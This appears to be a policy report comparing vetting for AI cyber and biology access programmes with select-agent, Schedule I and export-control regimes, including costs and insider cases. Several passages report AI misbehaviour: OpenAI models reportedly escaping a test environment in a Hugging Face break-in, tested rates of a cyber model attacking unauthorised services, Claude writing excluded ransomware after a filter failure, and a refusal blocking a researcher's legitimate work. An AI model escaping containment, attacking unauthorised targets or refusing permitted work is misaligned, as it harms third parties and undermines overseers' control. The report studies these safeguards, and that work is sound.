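Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation first fills in a form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then contacts it to confirm that the business is genuine. OpenAI itself then checks whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, and decides which tier it may use, with which models and in which account. Access to Red requires a separate decision and a company-wide sign-in system.

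Anthropic lists the documents that count as evidence, while OpenAI's guidance describes broader factors, such as risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This makes OpenAI's decisions harder for applicants to predict. OpenAI also warns that buying its products does not guarantee access.

Daybreak starts switched off even after approval, so approved users stay under the ordinary safeguards by default. An administrator turns it on for particular people or projects, and people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT account must also switch it on before they send a request. This limits how much an approved account can do by accident, but an insider who wants to misuse Daybreak only has to switch it on.

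### A separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its framework for dangerous capabilities (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). The previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was rated one level lower, High.

Astra is also rated Critical, yet OpenAI offers it to ordinary customers behind standard safeguards, so the rating alone does not determine who gets a model. GPT-6 Cyber differs because OpenAI trained it to be better at security work and to refuse less of it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that researchers had used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the software at the core of many servers, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. The total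 of 948 was more than five times that of a July study using GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, an AI security lab, found a smaller advantage over Astra, with the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.

All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but at the end of November GPT-6 Cyber still needed its own approval. OpenAI started with a small group of Red customers and planned to reach the rest over the following weeks, with a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. By default, API requests must come from network addresses that the customer has registered. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported further safeguards, including stricter identity checks, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests high-risk actions.

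OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. This followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's own models left their test environment. To test the training, OpenAI gave the model a hard task, surrounded it with other services that were deliberately easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations.

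This safeguard addresses the risk that a model could attack a neighbouring server when an honest tester sets it to work on another, which background checks cannot prevent. It does much less about a dishonest tester, because the model still relies on the user to say which targets are authorised.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI treats work for clients separately. Members may not use Daybreak to provide security services to customers. Firms that want to do so must go through a partner programme, which allows either a tightly limited product or a managed service that the partner's own staff run.

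### Biology

OpenAI runs a separate programme for biology that only organisations, such as hospitals or universities, can join. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to prove its identity and describe research that fits its institution's mission. Approved uses include developing drugs and vaccines, public-health work, analysing genetic data and supervised teaching.

The contract resembles the select-agent rules for Tier 1 laboratories in some respects. The customer confirms that staff have a way to report misconduct and that it has basic controls against insider threats, such as regular reviews of who has access. It also confirms that a named person watches for insider threats and oversees the programme, a role similar to a laboratory's Responsible Official. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and must report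 any change that makes its application out of date.

The consequences of breaking the terms come from contract law. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If a third party wins damages because a customer broke the terms, the customer has to pay OpenAI's costs, unless the customer is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version online.

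This programme covers OpenAI's general-purpose models. Organisations must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which gives access to OpenAI's most capable biology models, much as Red customers need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a narrower route. Selected institutions that already had a service contract could request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviewed their biosafety and security controls, then allowed more detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons.

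Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and life sciences. Approval for cybersecurity does not cover life sciences, so a company that both defends networks and develops vaccines would need separate permission for each.

### Google's early release of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, but did not release it to the public. A selected group of defenders got it first, without its cyber guardrails, through the Fairwind Program (Kovacs 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers would get it later (Zorz 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google planned to start the wider release with paying API customers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, but had no date for a general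 launch (Kanchwala 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*).

Google's launch gave defenders both early access to the model and access without guardrails. Early access is a head start that ends when the public gets the model. Access without guardrails is a capability exemption like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and it can continue after a general launch. Shao was still describing guardrail-free access for vetted defenders in November.

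### The AI programmes beside the three regimes

The government regimes and the company programmes check many of the same things, such as who the applicant is and what work they plan. They differ more in how they handle refusals. If the DEA wants to refuse a researcher, the researcher can have a hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory or scientist refused access to select agents can appeal in writing, and an exporter can ask the State Department to reconsider a licence decision.

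Anthropic's programme rules provide no appeal, but a refused applicant can apply again after a week. Under OpenAI's onboarding guide, customers who think their eligibility is wrong can send a correction request to their account team. In both cases, the company that refused the applicant also decides whether to reverse the refusal.

Schedule I registrations expire after one year and select-agent certificates after at most three, so holders must go back to the regulator to renew them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme rules set no expiry date for approvals. Anthropic can review a member at any time, but its rules don't require scheduled reviews.

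| | Who decides | Legal basis | What the approval covers | Main checks | Term | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule I research | DEA, with HHS reviewing the science | Controlled Substances Act | A researcher, named drugs and an approved plan | Competence, scientific merit, storage, state authority | One year | Hearing |
| Select agents | CDC or USDA | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 | A site with named agents, plus each person with access | Inspection of the site, FBI check on people | Up to three years | Written appeal |
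| ITAR | State Department | Arms Export Control Act | A transfer or agreement with a named foreign recipient | Item, recipient, intended use | Set by each licence or agreement | Request to reconsider |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | Contract | An organisation or individual at one tier; client services separately | Identity, evidence of security work, attested controls | No set expiry | New application after seven days |
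| OpenAI Daybreak | OpenAI | Contract | An organisation or individual at one tier; GPT-6 Cyber separately | Identity, suitability, account security | No set expiry | Correction request to the account team |
| OpenAI, biology | OpenAI | Contract | An organisation, for the uses in its application | Identity, research purpose, attested insider controls | No set expiry | No appeal in the terms |
| Google Fairwind | Google | Google's own terms | Selected defenders | Vetting by Google | – | – |

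## What does vetting cost, and who is kept out?

Officials or company staff in these regimes and programmes spend hours on each application, and applicants spend money on locks, certificates and paperwork. Qualified people wait, sometimes for months, and others never apply because the process looks too slow or too expensive. Budgets record the hours and the money, but delay is harder to price, and nobody counts the studies that scientists decided not to start.

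### Fewer papers for the same money

Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, tried in 2010 to measure what the select-agent laws of 2001 and 2002 did to research. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola, left out those the laws did not affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with US research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients and is not a select agent. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported the average number of papers for each million dollars of funding:

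| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost of an anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose too, by roughly half, although the new laws did not cover *Klebsiella*. If that rise reflects microbiology in general, something particular to select agents made an anthrax paper about 3.7 times as expensive and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as expensive.

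The laws need not have been the cause. The team acknowledged that it could not match grants to particular papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, listed other possible causes, including the price of laboratory animals, the cost of animal studies in high-containment rooms, and universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked at the CDC and had co-chaired the committee behind the first select-agent rules, so was partly defending their own work, but the objections are fair. Funding also rose after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly receives more money may spend years building laboratories before it publishes much.

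Scientists published more papers on Ebola and anthrax each year, and more institutions took part, although the team had expected a few large ones to dominate. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggested that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Co-authorship with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but fell for anthrax work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The laws apply least to that work, so they may not explain the decline.

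The study is decent evidence that each dollar produced less select-agent research after 2002, but much weaker evidence of how much of that decline came from vetting.

### What applicants pay

Most of the detail on compliance spending comes from interviews. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) asked a limited number of scientists, safety officers and companies what the select-agent rules had cost them. They offer the answers as illustrations, not estimates. Interviewees said that checking one person for Tier 1 work can cost over $2,000, that maintaining security equipment costs about as much as buying it, and that universities had no federal grants for the upkeep. In an earlier survey that Morse cites, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research money.

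A laboratory's layout can matter as much as its budget, because it affects how many people must be vetted. After 2012, many universities rearranged their laboratories so that fewer people could reach Tier 1 agents. Public health and veterinary laboratories often could not, because their staff test for many diseases in shared, open rooms, so they would have had to vet nearly everyone. At $2,000 per person, a university that closes off one room for eight people pays $16,000, while a diagnostic laboratory with 60 staff in shared rooms pays $120,000. Several public health and veterinary laboratories gave up Tier 1 work or left the programme altogether, which matters because they test samples in an outbreak.

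Costs are lowest for those who already meet the rules. Laboratories with Defense Department funding already had strong security before 2012, so they spent little on the new requirements. Contract research companies recover their costs by charging clients more. Those clients are usually government agencies, so unless their budgets grow, the extra security leaves less money for research.

Drug researchers need safes, surveillance and tracking systems, which even experienced institutions may lack, according to *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research*. Every site has to pay for these. *Illegal Drugs Laws*, which covers the British rules, describes a project to develop relatives of MDMA to treat the involuntary movements of Parkinson's disease. After shops began selling similar compounds for recreation, Britain banned them so broadly that the ban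 also covered the project's compounds. The research stopped because some collaborating sites could not afford licences.

ITAR registration carries an annual fee, and in January 2025 the State Department raised the lowest one from $2,250 to $3,000. A two-person machine shop that makes a single listed part must pay it. Large defence companies pay more because fees rise with the number of approvals, but the fee is a far smaller share of their income. Universities avoid many of ITAR's costs by staying within the fundamental-research exclusion, but they have to refuse some contracts to do so.

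### How long people wait

Delay does the most harm where approvals must be obtained one after another. A trial of cannabis in people needs clearance from the FDA, an ethics committee and often the state before the researcher can apply to the DEA, and the FDA then reviews the study again. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* (Barnett, Vest and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a psychedelic trial can take one to two years, or longer, from finished protocol to first dose. Its authors include former FDA and DEA staff and people who run such trials.

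The DEA accounts for only part of that time. It takes several months to issue a Schedule I licence, according to *Psychedelics and the Serotonin Hypothesis of Eating Disorders*. Finding and preparing treatment rooms and drug storage can take another several months to a year. Individual cases can take far longer. The Scientist's *State Marijuana Legalization Aids Research Very Little* reports that the psychiatrist Staci Gruber spent four years getting approval to test a cannabinoid product for anxiety.

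Getting a research licence can be slow even when the drug is legal. After Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018, researchers planning a trial of cannabinoids in people with HIV needed a new research licence. *Feasibility of a Randomized, Interventional Pilot Clinical Study of Oral Cannabinoids* reports that getting it took 11 months.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances between February 2018 and January 2020, but research organisations named the time needed for approval as a barrier. GAO did not interview the 28 applicants and had no way to count people who decided against applying. The perfect approval rate could mean that the requirements deterred unsuitable applicants, or that there were none to deter and the requirements only delayed suitable researchers.

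Deadlines help if the agency has to meet them. The 2025 drug law limits some waits to 30 or 45 days, but only for certain projects, according to BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026). The DEA had set no clear timetable for religious groups' petitions to use controlled drugs, which took at least eight months, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2024). A 2008 presidential directive gave the State Department 60 days to decide a weapons export licence application, with exceptions for national security. An engineer who needs new approval for each foreign partner may face that wait several times in one project.

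New staff must pass an FBI check before working with select agents. Berger and colleagues were told that these checks took from one to a few months for US citizens and much longer for foreign nationals, whose records are harder to obtain. Until the check clears, a new scientist contributes little but still draws a salary from the grant. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreign nationals for this reason. One university veterinary laboratory, which often hired the spouses of foreign students as technicians, gave the waits as one of its reasons for not registering.

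Army laboratories add rules of their own. The virologist Lisa Hensley needed about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory in 1998. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that by 2010, newcomers took six to nine months just to reach the level below, where they train.

### Work that nobody started

The number of registered institutions is a rough guide to how much work stopped. When officials drafted the tougher select-agent rules in 2002, they counted 1,653 laboratories holding listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. Morse gives just over 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012. By the end of 2024 there were 230, and over those 12 years the number of approved people fell from more than 13,000 to 8,902. These counts overstate the loss, because one institution can have many laboratories, the government has taken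 some agents off the list, and some laboratories had unused samples in a freezer.

Other laboratories did give up work they valued. Berger and colleagues found that many let their registrations lapse after the rules changed in 2005, and more withdrew after 2012. Many of those that stayed cut their programmes for visiting scientists, and so lost training and collaboration, because the host usually insisted on vetting visitors whom another laboratory had already vetted. Young scientists can also choose a different field. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*, one researcher said that many of their students did not want to get involved with select agents.

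The National Institute on Drug Abuse, the main federal funder of addiction research, told Congress that the rules on Schedule I substances can "deter or prevent scientists" from studying them, as Filter's *NIDA to Congress* reported. Exploratory work suffers most, because researchers can't describe it in advance. Ramos, a neuroscientist, told The Transmitter about using DOI, a psychedelic that researchers could then order freely, to study how the brain processes touch. The DEA had proposed putting DOI in Schedule I, and Ramos expected to lose the freedom to try things because each experiment would need to go to the DEA.

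All of this testimony comes from people who dislike the rules or fund those who do. It is also the only kind available, because auditors can't find applications for studies that nobody started.

### The wait for an AI exemption

The AI programmes are far quicker. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026) describes how Claude refused to help Helton, a security researcher, look for patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Helton applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and got in a few days later. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude then wrote some anyway. Helton called the vetting not "exactly robust". But Claude wrote the ransomware because the filter failed, and a longer review of Helton's application would not have prevented that.

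In July, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within two business days, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Since October, a two-day target has applied only to Defense Access. Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target, and Specialized Access has no target. The six-person testing firm from the previous section needs a second approval for client work, so it would wait about three weeks before using its exemption on paid work if Anthropic met both targets.

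Some people could not get in for reasons unrelated to trust. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their prompts. Many such organisations handle confidential material. By October, those with an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models could take part, at least for work on their own systems. In July, customers who reached Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service could not apply, and most still couldn't in October, because Bedrock did not support the human review of flagged requests that the programme requires. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that Anthropic's form directed them to apply through Cursor, which had no way to do so. Cursor replied that it was working on access and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

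The evidence required for Red Team Access also favours established organisations. A young software company may have a skilled tester but no security certificate, annual report or long-running bug bounty scheme to submit. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to let the testing firm apply, but a tester who has just left a large company to work alone can't easily qualify either. A new one-person firm without an accreditation or public credit in its own name doesn't meet even the small-firm requirements, which include a year of registration and a second certified tester.

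### What access has been worth

Refusing or delaying access matters more when the access is valuable, and early users of Anthropic's Mythos model found many software flaws with it. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 partners in April 2026, through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team judged that the model raised false alarms less often than human testers. Across all partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

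Mozilla's figure is the most informative because it counts repairs, and a flagged flaw helps nobody until someone confirms and fixes it. All the figures come from organisations that Anthropic chose, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. These companies own vast amounts of code and employ people who can act on the results, so a small firm would find far fewer flaws.

These figures still give a sense of the harm delay can do. Ten thousand flaws among 50 partners is 200 each, or about 50 a week if the partners found them over roughly a month. A two-week wait would have left the average partner unaware of about 100 serious flaws it would otherwise have known about. Each would have caused harm only if an attacker found it first, but much of the risk would have fallen on outsiders, such as Firefox users, who had no part in the application. Other defenders did wait, because Anthropic extended access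 to about 150 organisations only in June, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).

### An illustration: 500 applications a week

Reviewers' time is the easiest cost to calculate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company receives 500 applications a week and spends three hours on each. That is 1,500 hours of work, so at 40 hours a week each, the company needs 38 reviewers who do nothing else. If meetings and training take up a quarter of their time, it needs 50. For comparison, the select-agent programme granted about 81 personal approvals a week in 2024.

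Now suppose a popular new model doubles the applications to 1,000 a week, and the company hires nobody. Its 38 reviewers still have 1,520 hours, which they can spend in three ways:

| Choice | Time per application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review everyone faster | About 1.5 hours | No backlog, but half the scrutiny |
| Keep the same depth | 3 hours | About 507 decisions a week, and 493 more applications waiting every week |
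| Sort by risk | 1 hour for 800 low-risk cases, 3.6 hours for 200 high-risk ones | No backlog, and more scrutiny where mistakes matter most |

If reviewers keep examining applications in the same depth, nearly 2,000 are waiting after four weeks, and a new applicant faces a delay of almost four weeks. Faster reviews look better from outside because the company still meets its target, but reviewers have less time to phone a referee or check a test report. Sorting by risk works only if reviewers can identify low-risk cases before studying them, and a dishonest applicant has an incentive to appear low-risk. Anthropic's tiers sort applicants partly by what they ask for, which is harder to fake.

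Refusals also add to the load, because rejected applicants can reapply. If the imaginary company turned down a fifth of its original 500 applications and everyone it refused reapplied each week with the same odds, it would receive 625 applications a week and need 47 reviewers.

### Are the costs worth paying?

The case for accepting the burdens of vetting starts with how easily someone could get dangerous pathogens without it. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had trained in microbiology and had ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from a US supplier. Morse recounts that Harris faxed the company a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory, and the company shipped the vials four days after he ordered them. The staff grew suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited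 him from having them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

A visit to the address would have exposed him. Such checks look cheap compared with the harm done by the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. Even if all 8,902 people approved at the end of 2024 had needed a $2,000 assessment, the total would have been about $18 million. The scientists who bear the burden mostly accept it. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, none of which involved a theft. This is consistent with the checks having worked, but thefts may have been rare anyway.

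The reply is that this justifies checking who people are, but much of the cost comes from other requirements. Casman's interviewees complained most about paperwork, such as recording exact volumes when they moved a few drops between containers in the same room. The microbiologist Paul Keim said that counting samples of something that reproduces "creates a false sense of security". Many of the listed agents also exist in nature, where a trained person could collect them. Burdens tend to stay once officials impose them. *Trimming tiers* notes that officials have changed the Tier 1 list only twice, adding an agent each time, and have published no criteria for removing one.

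Alternatives weaken the case for vetting AI users too. An attacker whom Anthropic rejects can download an open model, as Hugging Face's defenders did, so vetting withholds only the capabilities that the open model lacks. Mozilla's results suggest that this gap was large for Mythos in April. It would be much smaller for a model that open rivals have already matched, so the same review would add less safety. Anthropic's targets depend on the type of work, not the strength of the model. Defense Access, with its two-day target, includes the Mythos models, although filters still block the most dangerous requests.

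## Can vetting stop an approved insider?

Vetting can stop some people who already intend harm when they apply. It does much less about people whose intentions change after approval, and very little about an approved person who lends out access or loses control of it. Three well-known American insider cases and an April 2026 incident with Anthropic's Mythos model mostly involved these later problems.

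### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. He created and kept a flask of anthrax spores known as RMR-1029. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), genetic tests had traced the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters to that flask by 2007.

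Investigators then looked at everyone with access to the flask, or to the samples Ivins had sent to two other laboratories, and ruled out everyone but him. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he did not do before or afterwards, and he could not explain why. His vaccine programme was close to failing in the months before the attacks and revived after them. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone. He died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the case.

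The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the laboratory work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask but did not prove the link, partly because some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. Someone would also have had to grow a new batch from the flask, and the review committee could not tell how much skill that took or whether it took days or months. This weakens the department's argument that few people besides Ivins had the ability. The committee did not review the rest of the evidence and took no view on his guilt.

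Poor security at the laboratory also made it difficult to build a case by elimination. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes two 2002 reviews, which found that new staff had started work with dangerous germs before their background checks were finished, and that the personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. Any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have taken a few drops of anthrax, enough to grow the rest elsewhere. The FBI had to rule out as many as 419 people. If it was wrong about Ivins, the most likely alternative is still someone with access to a laboratory's stock, because the only recorded natural outbreak of the strain in the letters was in Texas in 1981.

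In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records. According to CBS News' *Panel*, it found that his psychiatric history, which began before the Army hired him in 1980, would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if officials had known about it. He left this history off his annual medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms and signed waivers that opened his records. No investigator interviewed her or read the records. In his last months at work, colleagues noticed his decline, including a black eye from a drunken fall, and did not report it.

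The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not have to reinvestigate him until 2009. He must also have passed the FBI check that the 2002 law introduced, since he kept his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007. That check bars people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, but not people who seek treatment voluntarily, so a scientist with a long history of psychiatric care can pass it.

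The panel's findings rely on hindsight. It studied a man the FBI had already named as the killer, and its chairman had been an FBI consultant on the case (Ryan, *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*, 2011). *Amerithrax* (Virtual Biosecurity Center, 2012) reports that none of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists. Research has found that mental illness is no more common among jailed terrorists than in the general population. A rule against hiring anyone with a psychiatric history would therefore exclude many honest scientists, miss most terrorists, and give people a reason to hide or avoid treatment.

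The motive that prosecutors described, Ivins's fear of losing his programme, also dates from 2001. An investigator who read every record in 1980 could have found that the applicant was unstable, but could not have found a plan made 21 years later.

### Checks that continue after approval

The Army responded first, adopting a programme in 2003 that now requires staff in its highest-security laboratories to undergo regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening. After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, officials considered requiring a similar programme at every laboratory that held select agents.

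The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts that advises the government, opposed the idea. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) found very little evidence that measures such as polygraphs, psychological tests and credit checks could identify an insider threat. The board feared that a heavy programme would drive talented young scientists into other fields and isolate those who stayed, which might itself make an insider threat more likely. It also learned that some monitoring already took place between renewals. The FBI gets an automatic alert when police arrest an approved person, and had begun to check approved names against its databases about every six months. But when the board made its recommendation, officials had not briefed it on what the investigation of the most relevant case, the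 anthrax attacks, had found about staff reliability.

A National Research Council committee reached similar conclusions in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). It considered adding a credit check, since money has motivated many spies, but could not find a sensible threshold because many students have large debts and scientists from abroad may have no American credit history. Like the NSABB, the committee suggested ranking select agents by danger, so that any extra checks would apply only to the most dangerous.

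Officials took that course in HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), the rule that created Tier 1. The rule added security requirements for the most dangerous agents, including the continuing suitability checks described earlier, in which staff report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

Self-reporting and peer reporting both failed with Ivins, who concealed his history while his colleagues stayed silent. A formal reporting system should help colleagues who notice something but don't know whom to tell. It helps less when a friend doesn't want to end someone's career, and hardly at all when an insider behaves normally.

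### J. Reece Roth and the foreign students

J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, consulted for a small company with an Air Force contract. The company was developing a way to control the flight of military drones using plasma, an electrically charged gas. Roth could see the technical data but needed an ITAR licence to share it with a foreign national. He knew that export controls applied, and had signed a subcontract that said so.

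According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal decision in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth wanted a Chinese graduate student on the project. A former student of his who helped run the company objected, so they agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data at the company and the Chinese student would work at the university without it. This arrangement broke down, and the Chinese student eventually got the weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to a test device that counted as a defence article.

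When Roth proposed that the Iranian student replace the Chinese one, the company objected again, and he took the question to the university. Its export-control officer decided that the data was controlled and warned Roth not to take any of that data on a lecture trip to China. The Chinese student left the project. In May 2006 Roth made the trip, carrying a paper report, a flash drive of project files, and a laptop holding a proposal that contained export-controlled information from Boeing's weapons division. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip, but Roth had his student email him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's account.

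A jury convicted Roth on 17 counts, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the next tests would use a commercial aircraft. The court disagreed, ruling that the controls cover every stage of a project whose goal is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List. According to Air Force OSI's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Roth's conviction was the first for a deemed export.

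Colleagues spoke up in this case, unlike in Ivins's. The company objected twice, and the university's officer gave the right answer and got the student removed. But the officer could only warn Roth about the trip, and Roth still had the files. More vetting of Roth would probably not have helped, because he was a respected professor who openly asked to use foreign students and thought the restrictions were unnecessary. Controls on the data, such as keeping the reports on the company's computers, would have helped more.

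### Sonja Farak and the drug standards

Sonja Farak was a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory in Amherst that tested drugs seized by police. The state's page *Sonja Farak drug lab cases* dates her misconduct from August 2004 to January 2013. She stole from the seized drugs and consumed the laboratory's standards, the reference drugs that chemists compare with a sample to identify it. Authorities said she was high almost every day for eight years, according to NBC Boston. She pleaded guilty in 2014 to stealing cocaine.

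The harm spread far beyond the missing drugs. In *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dismissed drug convictions that rested on Farak's certificates and methamphetamine convictions from her entire time at the laboratory. It also dismissed every case the laboratory tested from January 2009 until it closed in January 2013, including those other chemists handled. Chemists share a laboratory's reference standards, so one person's theft can cast doubt on everyone's results.

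The court found that members of the state Attorney General's office had deceptively withheld evidence about the misconduct. The same court had ordered a thorough investigation in 2015, two years after the laboratory closed, which led to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Investigative Report Pursuant to Commonwealth v. Cotto* (2016). Until then, nobody had properly established how long the misconduct had lasted.

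The dates do not show whether Farak had a drug problem when the laboratory hired her or developed one soon afterwards. Regular drug tests would have had a good chance of catching her either way, since someone who takes drugs almost daily will rarely pass. The National Research Council's 2009 committee found too little evidence to say that drug tests would reduce the insider threat in pathogen laboratories. The Farak case does not contradict that conclusion, because a drug test can catch a chemist who steals drugs to take them, but there is no reason to expect it to catch a scientist who steals bacteria for an attack.

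### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the partners in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that people outside the programme had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's system. It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that system or affected Anthropic's core systems.

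Bloomberg reported the remaining details. The users were a small group that shared information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. At least one of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, which reportedly helped the group get in. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. Its claim to have acted out of curiosity is much harder to check. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access.

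If the reports are right, Anthropic's choice of partners was not the problem, because the group came in through a supplier that had never applied for the programme. The select-agent rules try to close this gap by covering everyone who could get access to a select agent, whoever employs them. The Army had a similar gap before 2002, when its auditors found that contractor laboratories did not screen the people who worked with anthrax.

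David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have the model, but gave no evidence beyond the leak. His point about numbers is stronger, because each new organisation brings its own staff and suppliers, and Anthropic can vet the organisation far more easily than all of its staff and suppliers.

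### Which checks address which failure

The four cases involve different failures, which need different checks:

| Failure | Checks that can help | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ill intent already present at vetting | Proof of identity and employer, criminal and intelligence records, calls to referees, follow-up of anything the applicant discloses | People with clean records or convincing false evidence |
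| Intent that develops after approval | Arrest alerts, repeated background checks, drug tests, reports from colleagues, approvals that expire | People whose change nobody notices or reports |
| Access lent or stolen | Personal logins, sign-in methods that resist phishing, company-controlled devices, escorts, vetting of suppliers' staff | Users who knowingly share what they are allowed to see |

None of the four is a clear case of a person who sought access in order to misuse it. The closest known example is Larry Wayne Harris, who used a false letterhead to buy plague bacteria in 1995, when the law required no vetting. The lack of a clear case may mean that such people are rare, or that the checks since then have deterred or caught them. Refused applicants seldom become well known, so a list of known insiders makes vetting look weaker than it is.

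The Federal Select Agent Program also warns that others may coerce or manipulate an approved person into helping them. That person may have passed every check honestly and may be afraid to report the pressure. Confidential reporting could help, as could a rule against working alone with the most dangerous material.

By this measure, the AI programmes are strongest on stolen access, because their sign-in and device rules make it harder to use somebody else's login. To guard against ill intent, Anthropic requires staff background checks for Red Team Access, but it takes the customer's word for them. The programmes are weakest against a tester who was honest when approved but has since changed, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber approvals do not expire. For that risk, the companies mostly rely on monitoring how people use the model. OpenAI's biology contract goes further by including regular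 access reviews.

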